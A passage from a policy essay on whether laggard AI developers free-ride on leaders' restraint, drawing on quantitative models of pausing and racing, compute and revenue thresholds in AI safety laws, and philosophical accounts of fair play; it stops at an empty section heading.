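The example also shows why the size of the leaders' effort matters. If their restraint lowered the risk only from 6 to 5.9, a refuser would gain just a tenth of a point from it. The refuser might be wrong to obstruct a complete scheme worth 4.5, but would hardly be free-riding on the leaders' restraint.

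All this assumes that a laggard's own models become no more dangerous while the leaders wait. They very well might.

### A follower that learns from the leader

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, drops that assumption in a model of two rival countries, one of them six months ahead. The model has four main parts:

1. Capability runs on a scale from 0, where AI can automate the engineering of machine learning, to 1, where AI surpasses human scientists in every field. The leader covers this distance in 18 months at full speed, and each country's computing power keeps growing even when its research stops.
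2. Danger comes partly from having powerful models in use and partly from training stronger ones. Safety research reduces both. A year of it at the normal rate cuts the danger at every later stage to about 36 percent of what it would have been.
3. The follower starts just below 0 and poses no risk of catastrophe until it gets there. After that it faces the same dangers as the leader, but it learns about safety only half as fast.
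4. The follower advances through its own research and by learning from the leader, which closes about 10.6 percent of the remaining gap each month. At the start, learning from the leader supplies 81 percent of its progress.

Gan derived the 81 percent from two judgments by the AI Futures Project rather than from measurements. The judgments were that the follower is about six months behind and that it would need about twelve months to catch a leader that had stopped. Catching up takes longer than the lag because the follower has less left to learn from the leader as it gets closer, and must cover the remaining distance mostly through its own research. In a simplified version, where the follower's own research runs at a constant speed, the catch-up time is ln(1 + *u*)/δ, where δ is the share of the gap that learning closes each month and *u* is the follower's speed of learning from the leader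 divided by the speed of its own research, both taken at the moment the leader stops. When *u* is about 4, catching up takes twice as long as the six-month lag.

The results depend heavily on when the danger ends. In the first column below, the first country to reach the top of the scale somehow ends the danger from both countries. In the second, each country remains dangerous until it reaches the top itself.

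| What the countries do | Risk if the first to finish ends the danger | Risk if each must finish |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | 80% | 99% |
| The leader alone pauses for 12 months and continues safety research | 29% | 94% |
| Both pause for 24 months and continue safety research | 7% | 79% |
| The leader alone does its research with older models | 87% | 97% |
| The leader alone obeys a ceiling on monthly risk | 97% | 99% |

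In the first column, a follower that keeps racing while the leader pauses for 12 months gets a 51-percentage-point reduction in risk without doing anything. Joining that pause would lower the risk only from 29 to 27 percent, a far more lopsided split than in the invented example. That small gain seems to support the refusers, but it applies only to a 12-month pause, and the follower's main contribution would be to make a longer one possible. The leader can't pause alone for more than 12 months without being overtaken, but two countries that pause together can continue for 24 months and bring the risk down to 7 percent.

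In the second column, the leader's year-long pause lowers the risk by only 5 percentage points, because the follower goes on to build dangerous systems with poor safety knowledge. The follower's own citizens benefit as little as anyone. Published research matters most in this case. If the follower adopts half of the leader's safety progress, the risk after the pause is 47 percent instead of 94. The first column is more favorable, but it also depends on a drastic event. Gan's example is a "defensive intervention" by whoever finishes first. A follower might not count an intervention against its own AI program as a benefit.

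The last two rows matter for the current proposals, because in the first column a leader's restraint raises the total risk. In the second column, where catastrophe is almost certain anyway, it changes little. Doing research with older models is roughly what Amodei's waiting period would require. In Gan's model this lowers the risk from the leader's own systems, taken alone, from 75 to 68 percent. But it slows the leader late in the process, when capabilities are already high, which lets the follower get close at the most dangerous stage. The follower's contribution to the total risk rises from 13 points to 36. Lifland likes the waiting period and wants a longer one, but he was estimating how much time it would gain, and he also thinks that making the risk very small requires a deal with China. The two results are compatible, and together they suggest that a waiting period confined to American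 companies could gain time and still leave everyone, including laggards, in more danger.

The exact percentages depend on uncertain assumptions. The 75 percent risk for a leader racing alone is a judgment that Gan took from the AI Futures Project and treats as the upper end of a range. If the rapid period lasts 36 months instead of 18, a pause by the leader alone leaves a risk of 49 percent instead of 29, even when it starts at the best moment. Still, the model gives a reason to doubt both sides' usual assumption that whatever slows a leader must make the laggards safer.

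### One company against a common rule

A laggard may be a company in the same country as the leaders, under the same laws. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) uses the same account of capability and danger to study three equal companies. Each spends 5 percent of its computing power on safety and chooses how to split the rest between making AI more capable and serving customers. A catastrophe at any of the three destroys all of them. Otherwise, one company wins a large commercial prize, and a year's head start over a rival multiplies a company's odds against that rival by 2.5.

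The three companies race mainly because each wants to win the prize. If one rule bound them all, they would accept another month of delay that reduced cumulative danger by just 0.25 percent, enough to make up for what they lose by waiting. A company deciding for itself would require a reduction of 8.3 percent. Of that, 0.25 percentage points again make up for waiting, 0.5 arise because the company counts only its own third of the danger that its speed creates, and 7.5 come from its wish to win.

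Only the 0.5 resembles free-riding on other people's safety, and everything above it is ordinary rivalry. This usefully corrects the accusation of free-riding, but the split follows from the strength of rivalry Gan chose to make the companies race at the speed the scenario assumes. The two motives also strengthen each other, so rivalry accounts for between 39 and 91 percent of the difference in final risk between racing and a common rule, depending on which motive one removes first.

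When all three companies race, each uses half its computing power for capability research, and the risk of catastrophe is 75 percent. Under the best common rule, each uses 0.06 percent and the risk is 6 percent. If only one company cuts its share to 0.06 percent, the other two cut theirs from 50 to 35 percent, and the risk falls to 57 percent. One company's restraint therefore achieves about 27 percent of the risk reduction that the common rule achieves. If one company cuts its share only to 5 or 10 percent, it achieves a similar fraction of the smaller reduction that would result if all three did the same.

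The other two companies benefit from this. Their risk falls by 18 points, and by the model's formula each one's chance of winning the prize rises from a third to almost a half, because the company that slowed down is now about four years behind. A laggard gains in the same way when the leaders wait for it. By the same formula, a company one year behind two tied leaders has about a 17 percent chance of winning, which rises to a third if both leaders pause for a year.

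So the leaders are right that serious restraint by one of them would be valuable to its competitors, but a short delay would help little. At the model's rate of 8.3 percent a month, even if all three companies arrived three days later, the 75 percent risk would fall by only about a fifth of a percentage point. A restrained company also can't be sure that its rivals will slow down. Gan finds that when the prize is smaller, rivals respond to a little restraint by speeding up.

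The Accord doesn't limit speed, so in this model it doesn't slow the race, but it might make outsiders safer. If its audits led every company to raise the share of computing power it devotes to safety from 5 to 25 percent, the risk would fall from 75 to about 54 percent, even though the companies would use some of the safety gain to go faster. It is unknown whether the audits will raise that share by anything close to that much.

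### Copying a model and exploiting a delay

The term "free-riding" also comes up in a dispute over distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. In February 2026 OpenAI told American lawmakers that the Chinese developer DeepSeek was distilling its models, and called this free-riding on its capabilities. Later that month Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling Claude through fraudulent accounts.

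Those complaints, true or not, are about distillation rather than restraint. A developer could distill the leader's model even if the leader had never held anything back, and it would get more from a leader that was racing. In Gan's two-country model, the amount that the follower learns each month depends on how far ahead the leader is, so when the leader stops, the follower gains on it but advances more slowly than it would have if the leader had kept going. Similarly, the training delay that Lotz reported makes copiers wait longer for a stronger model to copy.

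The remedies differ too. Leaders can respond to copying by closing an account, limiting what a model reveals or suing over a breach of terms, but they can't prevent a particular company from benefiting from a lower risk of catastrophe. An accused developer may reply that it paid for its access, or that the leaders trained on other people's writing without asking. Whether good or bad, those replies are about contracts and property. Whether a developer has copied a leader's model doesn't determine whether it would accept a fair limit on speed.

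Copying affects restraint indirectly, by shortening the time a leader can pause. If the follower in Gan's model learned from the leader half as fast, the leader could pause for 15.2 months instead of 12, and the risk after its longest pause would be 18 percent instead of 29. The leaders therefore have a reason to mention distillation when they discuss pacing. The effect also gives them a reason to protect their AI models better, but it doesn't show that the developers who copy them are exploiting anyone's restraint.

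### A benefit that nobody can decline

Suppose the leaders do build a real scheme that makes the laggards safer, though the laggards never asked for it. Robert Nozick compared such cases to a gang that throws books into people's houses and then demands payment. He thought that people who refuse to pay are not being unfair.

Simmons addresses this problem by adding a condition of acceptance to fair play. As Song explains it, people owe a contribution only if they accept a scheme's benefits knowingly and willingly. They must understand that other people's cooperation produces the benefit, and they must not think it is forced on them or worth less than what they have to do in return. If people have to go and get a benefit, such as a place in a shared daycare, taking it counts as accepting it. If the benefit arrives anyway, a person accepts it only if she wants it enough to do her part. Song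 imagines a homeowner who gains from a neighborhood patrol but already has an elaborate alarm system, and who would honestly rather do without the patrol than take a turn walking the streets at night. On this view she owes the patrol nothing, and a laggard that understood the risks and would still rather live with them than slow down would owe the leaders nothing.

This excuse seems easy to abuse, since anyone can claim not to want a benefit. Simmons answers that ignorance doesn't excuse people who are to blame for it, such as a neighbor who avoids reading the notices about the patrol. A developer that refuses to look at the evidence about its own models is in a similar position. Song adds that we tend to judge refusers harshly because examples rarely include their reasons. Cullity's fisherman, who won't help clean the lake, seems unfair because nobody can see why he wouldn't want a clean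 lake. But Song describes a village that filters its water through the stomach linings of cows, where a vegetarian would sincerely rather drink dirty water than help slaughter the cows. Her refusal seems much less unfair, even though she has to drink the clean water like everyone else.

The vegetarian would be content if the filtering stopped. The comparison suggests that a laggard can truthfully say it doesn't want the leaders' restraint only if it would prefer them to race as well, with all the danger that would bring. If it hopes they will stay slow while it catches up, it wants the benefit of their restraint and objects only to restraining itself in return, and then it matters a good deal whether that demand is fair.

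Other philosophers think that acceptance is the wrong test for benefits of this kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of villagers who need wood to build a fence against tigers. The fence will protect everyone or nobody, it is plainly worth the effort to each villager, and the work is fairly shared. A villager who won't carry wood seems unfair even if he never asked for a fence. Protection from an AI catastrophe is much more like the fence than like Nozick's books, since nobody can supply it only to those who want it. This seems the better view for a scheme that lowered the risk and required a reasonable sacrifice from each developer. But the argument depends on the scheme being worth the effort to each developer who must contribute, and a waiting period that let a follower catch up at the most dangerous moment would not be.

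Even if a refuser is being unfair, it doesn't follow that others may force him to contribute. The villagers could build the fence by themselves and think badly of him. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, compulsion is justified only if the good is also important enough and people are unlikely to produce it otherwise. Leaders who want a law that binds laggards need to show both. Gan's three companies offer some support for the second condition, since each would gain by breaking a voluntary promise to go slowly.

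## How restraint rules divide the cost between leaders and laggards

A law that compelled laggards to slow down would have to specify what each developer must do, and the choice of rule largely determines who bears the burden. When laggards complain that restraint denies them the chance to catch up, they assume that it keeps the leaders ahead. Some rules do that, but others let the laggards catch up, and then the leaders complain instead.

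### One race under four rules

Suppose a leader stands at 100 on some scale of AI capability, a laggard stands at 70, and each gains 10 points a month. The gap is 30 points, and the lag is three months, because the leader stood at 70 three months ago. Without restraint, both the gap and the lag stay the same.

In an equal slowdown, both developers halve their speed to 5 points a month. The laggard loses nothing in points, because the gap stays at 30, but its lag in time doubles by the time it reaches 100. It now needs six months to cover the 30 points that the leader covered in three.

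Under a shared ceiling, no developer may go above 130. The leader reaches 130 after three months and stops. The laggard continues at full speed and catches up after six.

If the threshold is 100, only developers at or above that level slow to 5 points a month. The leader slows immediately, while the laggard keeps its speed until it reaches 100 three months later. By then the leader is at 115. From then on, both move at 5 points a month, so the gap stays at 15.

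Finally, the leader might slow to 5 points a month while somebody denies the laggard the chips it needs, limiting it to 3. After a year the leader is at 160 and the laggard at 106, a gap of 54. The table shows each developer's position after a year and the points it has given up compared with an unrestrained race.

| Rule | Leader | Laggard | Gap in points | Lag in months | Given up by leader / laggard |
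|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No restraint | 220 | 190 | 30 | 3 | 0 / 0 |
| Equal slowdown | 160 | 130 | 30 | 6 | 60 / 60 |
| Shared ceiling at 130 | 130 | 130 | 0 | 0 | 90 / 60 |
| Threshold at 100 | 160 | 145 | 15 | 3 | 60 / 45 |
| Slowdown with chip denial | 160 | 106 | 54 | 10.8 | 60 / 84 |

Under three of these rules the leader finishes the year at 160, so the most advanced AI is equally advanced in each case, but the laggard finishes anywhere from 106 to 145. A leader that wants chip denial therefore can't justify it by the need to slow the frontier, since the threshold slows the frontier just as much. It has to argue that a second developer close behind is dangerous in itself, which may well be true but needs separate evidence.

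The threshold halves the gap in points but leaves the lag at exactly three months, because the laggard follows the leader's path three months later, fast up to 100 and slow above it. An equal slowdown starts on a set date instead of at a set level, so the laggard has to climb from 70 to 100 at half the speed the leader did. This is a numerical example of List's complaint about the ladder. Both rules treat developers equally, the slowdown at each moment and the threshold at each stage of development. Tosi's standard of a basketball game with the same rules for both teams doesn't determine which kind of equality matters.

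Several current proposals resemble one of these rules. Altman's proposed cap on how smart AI may become relative to people would be a shared ceiling. Pacing AI development at home, combined with American export controls on chips, would be a slowdown with chip denial.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes a cap on the share of computing power that a company spends on making AI more capable. In its example, a company spends 64 percent on this. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. A company with ten times as many chips as its rival would still have ten times as much research computing under the cap. Gan assumes that the pace of research rises with the square root of the computing power used for it. On that assumption, a cut from 64 to 15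 percent roughly halves a developer's speed, whatever its size. The cap would therefore slow leaders and laggards almost equally, though it may be harder on laggards because a leader can use the freed chips to serve paying customers, while a start-up with few customers may have no use for them except safety research.

Amodei's waiting period adds a fixed number of days to each significant new model, so it doesn't fit any of the four. If a leader produces such a model every four months and then has to wait two, each cycle takes six months and the leader keeps two-thirds of its speed. A laggard that needs eight months per model would take ten and keep four-fifths. So the wait slows the fastest developer most, at least if developers get little research done while they wait.

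### What the example leaves out

The example leaves out what laggards learn from leaders. A slower leader gives them less to learn, so the threshold would probably narrow the gap by less than 15 points.

The example also treats the number of chips as fixed. In Gan's two-country model, computing power doubles every six months, even during a pause. After both countries have paused for 24 months, the follower's catch-up time has fallen from 12 months to 5.74 months, although neither has advanced. A gap that stays the same in points can therefore take much less time to close. A leader that slows down but keeps its lead in points will also have less time before the follower catches up if the leader later has to stop.

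Real progress also does not run at a steady 10 points a month. At full speed in Gan's model, a developer takes about 15 months to cover the first half of the capability scale and about three to cover the second. A developer following the same path six months behind the leader would be less than halfway up the scale when the leader finished. Doubling a lag from three months to six may therefore matter a great deal in the last year, even if it would matter little in an ordinary one.

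Catching up in capability doesn't guarantee commercial success. A laggard that matches the leader at a capability ceiling still has to win customers from a company that has had the better product for years. If the laggard falls behind instead, it may run out of investors before the rule has improved safety.

### Fixed costs

Much AI regulation makes companies do extra work rather than slow down. They have to write safety plans, test models, keep records and let auditors in, and some of this costs about the same however big the company is. If that fixed part costs $5 million a year, it takes 0.01 percent of revenue from a company that brings in $50 billion and 10 percent from one that brings in $50 million.

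Sacks used this argument at the end of November against a proposal to regulate models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. In *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, EconoTimes reports him saying that companies with more resources could absorb the expense more easily than smaller firms and independent developers. He is surely right about the direction of the effect, but the article gives no cost figure from which to judge its size.

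Published estimates of what safety rules cost frontier developers are hard to find. The nearest comparison may be a 2021 study for the European Commission by Andrea Renda and colleagues, which covered "high-risk" uses of AI such as screening job applicants. It estimated that a company with no quality management system would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up and about €71,000 a year to maintain it. For a company with €50 million in revenue, even the higher setup figure is less than 1 percent of that, which suggests that most developers could afford the record-keeping. But the study is a poor guide to the cost of testing whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, or of supporting evaluators who work inside the company, either of which could be far more expensive.

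A young company may have hardly any revenue, so it also makes sense to compare the cost of compliance with the cost of training. If an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, a training run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 70 million chip-hours and costs about $140 million. A run of 10²⁵ operations costs about $14 million. The hypothetical $5 million compliance cost would add 4 percent to the cost of the larger run and 36 percent to that of the smaller one. These figures are rough, and newer chips are cheaper per operation, but the figures explain why Sacks cares so much about a tenfold difference in training compute.

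Fines can also burden smaller companies more. New York's new law sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). A leader with $50 billion in revenue could treat a $3 million fine as a small business expense, since it would be 0.006 percent of revenue. For a company with $500 million in revenue, the same fine would be 0.6 percent.

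### Whom the thresholds bind

The usual remedy for fixed costs is to exempt small companies. California's SB 53, the first American law written for frontier developers, does this with a compute test and a revenue test. According to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, a "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a foundation model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Some duties apply to all frontier developers, but most apply only to "large" ones, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

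New York's RAISE Act uses the same two numbers. According to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026), every frontier developer must publish reports on its models and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Large developers must also register and publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risk.

The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, has a lower computing threshold and no revenue test. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then assess and reduce that risk, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. A developer can argue that its model doesn't pose systemic risk, and the European Commission can decide that a model below the threshold does.

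| Law | Operations used in training | Annual revenue | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ | More than $500 million for most duties | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | More than 10²⁶ | More than $500 million to require registration and a safety framework | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk duties | More than 10²⁵ | No test | Duties from August 2025, Commission enforcement from August 2026 |

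Illinois has also passed a law, SB 315, which takes effect in 2027. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the three state laws as covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. None of these duties limits how fast a company may develop AI, so the laws affect the race only through the work of complying with them.

The American laws deliberately spare small laggards. According to a California Assembly analysis, legislators added a $100 million revenue test to SB 53 "to avoid over-burdening smaller startups", and they later raised it to $500 million. Another Assembly analysis lists other concessions to the bill's opponents. Legislators excluded models below the compute threshold and dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. Under the final version, a company with $50 million in revenue doesn't face most of the duties, so the 10 percent burden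 in the example is largely hypothetical in California.

But the two tests measure size, which is only loosely related to whether a company leads or lags. A rich company with a mediocre model faces the full set of duties if its training exceeds the threshold. A start-up with billions from investors but no product yet faces only the lighter duties, however capable its model. A company that trains very efficiently can build a leading model while staying below the threshold.

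A fixed compute threshold also covers more companies over time. In October Sacks objected to a draft federal bill that set the threshold at 10²⁵ operations and that he said Anthropic had written. He conceded that some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but predicted that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", as quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He is right that coverage would grow. A start-up that now trains with a tenth of the threshold and doubles its computing every six months will cross it in about 20 months. Whether that matters depends mostly on whether the law also has a revenue test, which would exempt the start-up until its revenue grew.

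California's legislators expected the definitions to become outdated. According to a California Legislature analysis, they removed the attorney general's power to adjust who counts as a covered developer and instead required the state's technology department to recommend changes every year, beginning by 1 January 2027. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, still includes which companies the policy should cover in its list of choices California has to make.

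### What Anthropic's training figures imply

A month before that deadline, Anthropic gave California a good reason to reconsider the threshold. On 4 December 2026 its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which contained data on how the company's models have improved. He was replying to OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who had released similar data in November. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that set performance records, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. He credited rapid progress in algorithms.

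So some of the world's most capable models fall below the threshold that California and New York use to define a frontier model. Anthropic remains a frontier developer in both states as long as it has trained at least one model above the threshold, but duties attached to each frontier model don't necessarily apply to its other models. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, reports that Sam McCandlish, another of the company's founders, also thinks a 10²⁶ threshold alone can miss strong models, and that relying on it had left the Hugging Face incident outside the rules.

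Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ for large developers. McCandlish expects this to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains more efficiently and so has more models between the two thresholds. If so, this counts against the view that the lower threshold is purely a way of burdening rivals. The argument isn't conclusive, since only Anthropic can see its own figures and it doesn't know its competitors'. The argument also compares Anthropic with other large developers, whereas Sacks was worried about small ones.

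Sacks's numbers now look doubtful. He put leading models at roughly 10²⁷ operations, a hundred times the proposed threshold, but most of this year's Claude models used less than ten times the threshold. The disclosure also supports him, however, because if a company can reach the frontier with less than 10²⁶ operations, smaller companies may be able to build serious models too, and a threshold low enough to cover dangerous models will cover more laggards. Anyone who exempts laggards because they use little computing power can no longer assume that their models are weak.

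The same problem affects international limits. On the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026, *backslashN's Shortform*) called the disclosure bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring computing power. Plan A, a proposal by the AI Futures Project for a pause between the United States and China, would make advances in algorithms public and rely on inspectors to watch every cluster of chips large enough to exploit them. If smaller clusters were enough, inspectors would have more places to watch. Another user, Vladimir_Nesov, replied that much depends on how much computing the most dangerous capabilities need. He guessed that Anthropic's strongest models used more than 10²⁶ operations, and that even with newer methods a developer would need about 10²⁶ to match Claude Fable 5.0.

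A limit on computing power also differs from the neutral ceiling in the four-rule example, because it favors the developer with better algorithms. Suppose that nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and that the leader's algorithms get three times as much out of each operation. If both developers train at the limit, the laggard would need 3 × 10²⁶ operations to match the leader's model. It can close the gap by finding or copying better algorithms, but not by buying more chips, as laggards with money usually do.

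Pachocki proposed instead that common limits be based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before its later training. Each company would promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI had reached some milestone. Kaplan likes loss as a research tool but not as the sole basis for a limit, because it ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models practice tasks such as writing code. In his example, reported by Radar Digital, Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 had almost identical pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capability. A leader held at a common level of loss could therefore keep moving ahead if it was better at reinforcement learning. Kaplan warns that such a limit could also push developers to do more reinforcement learning, which would carry its own risks.

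Anthropic would rather combine several measures: what finished models can do, whether they can evade monitoring, and how much of the work of AI development they do themselves. This comes closer to a capability threshold, the rule that kept everyone's timing the same in the example. But it is also more expensive to apply and brings back the fixed costs, because it needs skilled evaluators with access to the company's internal work. A small developer can do the arithmetic about chips in an afternoon, though it is a crude way to judge danger.

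### How limits end

A laggard's loss also depends on how long a limit lasts. A freeze of known length delays its chance to catch up, but a freeze with no end date may remove that chance altogether. Suppose the leader is at 100 and gains 10 points a month, while the laggard is at 70 but has found a better method and can gain 12. Without a limit, the laggard catches up in 15 months. If both halve their speed, it needs 30. If both must freeze, it cannot catch up while the freeze lasts, and the leader keeps selling the better product and saving money for when the freeze ends.

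Laggards have reason to fear some limits without an end date, but not all. If the laggard can reach the ceiling, a longer limit keeps it level with the leader for longer. But the leader may pull ahead again as soon as the ceiling rises if it has used the time to collect more chips.

In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (July 2026), Finke examined how such limits might end and looked at eight precedents, including the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention and the Paris Agreement on climate change. None contains criteria for ending the whole treaty once it has achieved its purpose. The treaties mainly provide for a state that wants to leave before then.

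Finke imagines an agreement among China and the members of NATO that caps the computing power used in training and raises the cap in steps. The condition for each step should track the danger, be easy to verify, leave states enough sovereignty, and preferably have worked before. Meeting all four criteria at once is hard. A fixed date is easy to verify, but AI may be no safer by then. A council of experts could judge the danger directly, but governments might disagree with its judgment or resent being bound by it.

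Finke also expects companies with money at stake to work hard to satisfy the condition, whatever its purpose, and warns that others may try to keep the limits after AI has become safe enough to develop. A leader has a motive to prolong a freeze, and a laggard that has just caught up at a ceiling has the same motive to prolong the ceiling.

Finke recommends limits for a fixed period, after which a new organization, founded at the start, specifies the conditions for going further. States could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances. A fixed period is better for a laggard than an open-ended freeze because it guarantees a date on which somebody must reconsider the limits. But the new organization might not loosen them, so the laggard's protection depends on whether it has real influence there.

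The withdrawal clause is less reassuring to anyone outside the agreement. Finke suggests four months' notice, based on a scenario in which a non-signatory that was far behind acquires enough chips to train at the limit. Four months is about the fastest anyone has built a frontier data center, so the signatories would have time to stay ahead. Their worry is reasonable, since the non-signatory has accepted no restraint. But a government that already suspects the leaders of protecting their position will notice that the clause treats a laggard's catching up as an emergency.

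An agreement with no end date might not last. In Gan's model of two countries that pause together, each is tempted to resume in secret, and monitoring has to be good enough to deter both. As computing power grows, a secret effort would need less time to pass the frozen frontier, so deterrence requires ever more monitoring. After 18.9 months in the main example, monitoring costs more than either country gains from cooperating. If both countries verifiably do safety research during the pause, cooperation can last 25.5 months, and halving the cost of monitoring would extend it to 31.8. Doubling the cost would make the agreement impossible from the start. These figures depend on values that Gan assumed, but the growing need for monitoring is a reason for leaders as well as laggards to prefer a time limit with scheduled reviews.

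In the same model, a follower six months behind could catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12 if it had as many chips as the leader, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Leaders can therefore argue against equal terms on the grounds that a pause is easier to enforce when laggards are short of chips. Even if they are right, the laggards alone bear the burden of easier enforcement while both sides benefit, which seems a good reason for the leaders to give something in return.

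### The leaders' complaint

Leaders have the opposite worry, that restraint will set them back and help their rivals. Under the shared ceiling in the example, the leader gives up 90 points and its entire lead, while the laggard gives up 60 points and draws level. The leader may also have paid for much of the research that its rival is learning from. Amodei writes that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for the sake of its mission.

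He also thinks that a leading company has more influence over other companies' safety practices, though he admits that being ahead accelerates the field. He adds that authoritarian states must not be the first to build powerful AI. These beliefs are convenient for a leading company, and even a careless leader could say the same. They are more persuasive from a company that lets outsiders check what it does with its lead.

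How much a leader loses under a ceiling depends partly on why the ceiling exists. If nobody can safely build anything above 130, the leader had no good claim to the 90 points it gave up. It keeps its customers and income, and its real loss is its lead. If the ceiling is lower than safety requires, the leader gives up something valuable and has a much stronger complaint.

Exemptions raise a different problem, and the kind of exemption matters. With the threshold at 100, the laggard is exempt only until it reaches the level at which the leader had to slow down. The leader loses half its lead in points, but it still reaches every later level three months before its rival, as it would have without restraint. Its complaint that it is sacrificing for the laggard's progress is weak here, because the laggard faces the same limit at the same stage.

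Suppose the laggard is exempt because it is small. The leader advances 5 points a month and the laggard 10, so they are level at 130 after six months. The laggard then takes the lead and keeps moving twice as fast, with no limits on the most capable AI in the world. In this case the leader is right to complain, and so is everyone else who wanted frontier development to slow down. California and New York similarly exempt companies with less than $500 million in revenue from most duties. This does little harm in laws about reports and safety plans. But if legislators used the same revenue test in a speed limit, a well-funded company with no revenue could overtake every company that obeyed the limit.

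## How to tell an objector from a free-rider

A laggard's complaint can be justified and still be a pretext, so the leaders have to judge both whether their terms are unfair and whether that is why the laggard refuses them. If the laggard sincerely believes a bad argument, the leaders should respond with a better one. If it uses a good argument as a pretext, they should still fix the term, because it is unfair whatever the laggard's motive.

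### What the free-rider wants and does

Trifan (2020), in *What makes free riding wrongful?*, argues that free-riding is wrong because the free-rider acts on a preference that everyone else shares. Wieland (2024), in *Kantian Free Riding*, explains this view with two shared flats. In each, three people want the place clean but only two of them clean it. In the first flat, the two who clean would also rather not, but they don't act on that wish. The third does, so he is free-riding. In the second flat, the two enjoy cleaning as exercise, so the third does nothing unfair by leaving it to them.

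Trifan's view fits AI developers almost too well, since nearly all of them would like the risk to fall without having to slow down. A laggard that stays outside a safety scheme while the leaders slow down is acting on a wish the leaders share, but an objector has that wish too. As Wieland notes, people can want to do their duty and still not want to make the sacrifice it requires. Trifan's view may explain why it is wrong to refuse a fair scheme, but it doesn't help much in telling objectors from free-riders.

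Brown (2023), in *Impartiality and fair play revisited*, thinks the view also fails to match common beliefs about fairness. Brown compares Miguel, who jogs at night in a park that volunteers keep safe but never takes a turn on patrol, with Neda, who wakes to find that some elves have cleared the snow from her driveway and want a reasonable fee. Most people think Miguel owes something and Neda doesn't, although in both cases someone provided a benefit unasked and then dictated the repayment. Brown proposes instead that people act unfairly when they will accept others' work on their behalf but won't return the favor.

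That shifts attention from what a refuser would like to what it is willing to do, which comes much closer to separating an objector from a free-rider. It also raises the possibility of returning the favor in another way. Klosko discusses an example, used by Brown and another philosopher, Jiafeng Zhu, in which a runner won't help clean the paths he runs on but bakes cakes every week for the neighbors who do. A laggard that refuses to slow down but gives away its safety research is in a similar position, if the research is worth as much as the restraint.

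Wieland looks at the refuser's own plan, starting from a version of Immanuel Kant's test that the philosopher Christine Korsgaard developed. You state what you intend to do and why, imagine that everyone with that purpose does the same, and check whether you could still achieve it. Cullity's fisherman, who won't help to clean the lake, fails because if nobody helped, the fish would die and he would lose his living. But harmless plans can fail too. For example, someone who plays tennis on Sunday mornings to avoid a crowd would meet one if everybody did the same.

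Wieland distinguishes the tennis player from the fisherman by whether they care what others prefer. She would change her plans if too many others wanted the court at that hour, whereas he is at fault because he stays at home even if all the others would like to stay at home too. Caring about others' preferences can take effort. If a husband leaves the housework to his wife because she seems to want it that way, Wieland suggests that he do his share for some months and then ask her.

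On this account, a laggard free-rides if it would continue at full speed no matter how much the others wanted to do the same. An objector refuses a rule that burdens it unfairly but would accept a fair one. All developers could do this and still reach an agreement, as long as they can find a fair rule. A free-rider can't defend itself by saying that it is only competing. Wieland allows a runner to try as hard as he can to finish first, even though not everyone can win, but runners don't endanger one another by running fast. If every AI developer goes as fast as it can, one may win the race, but all lose the safety they wanted. Some leaders fail the same test because they push their own terms without caring whether laggards can accept them.

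Kelsall (2024), in *COVID-19 vaccine refusal as unfair free-riding*, argues that attitudes hardly matter. He is answering the philosophers Bradley and Navin, who hold that people who refuse vaccines usually aren't free-riders, because they think vaccines are dangerous and many have never heard of herd immunity. Bradley and Navin add that penalties would change a free-rider's mind but often make vaccine refusers more stubborn. Kelsall replies that whether vaccination is worth the burden is a matter of fact, so a false belief about it is no excuse.

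Kelsall is probably right that a mistaken refuser still benefits from what others do. But the others should respond differently to a mistake than to a pretext, because evidence can correct a mistake but has little effect on a pretext. Kelsall also distinguishes objecting to being compelled from objecting to contributing. A laggard could have good reasons to oppose a law on pacing and still owe the restraint the law would require.

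### Refusers who fool themselves

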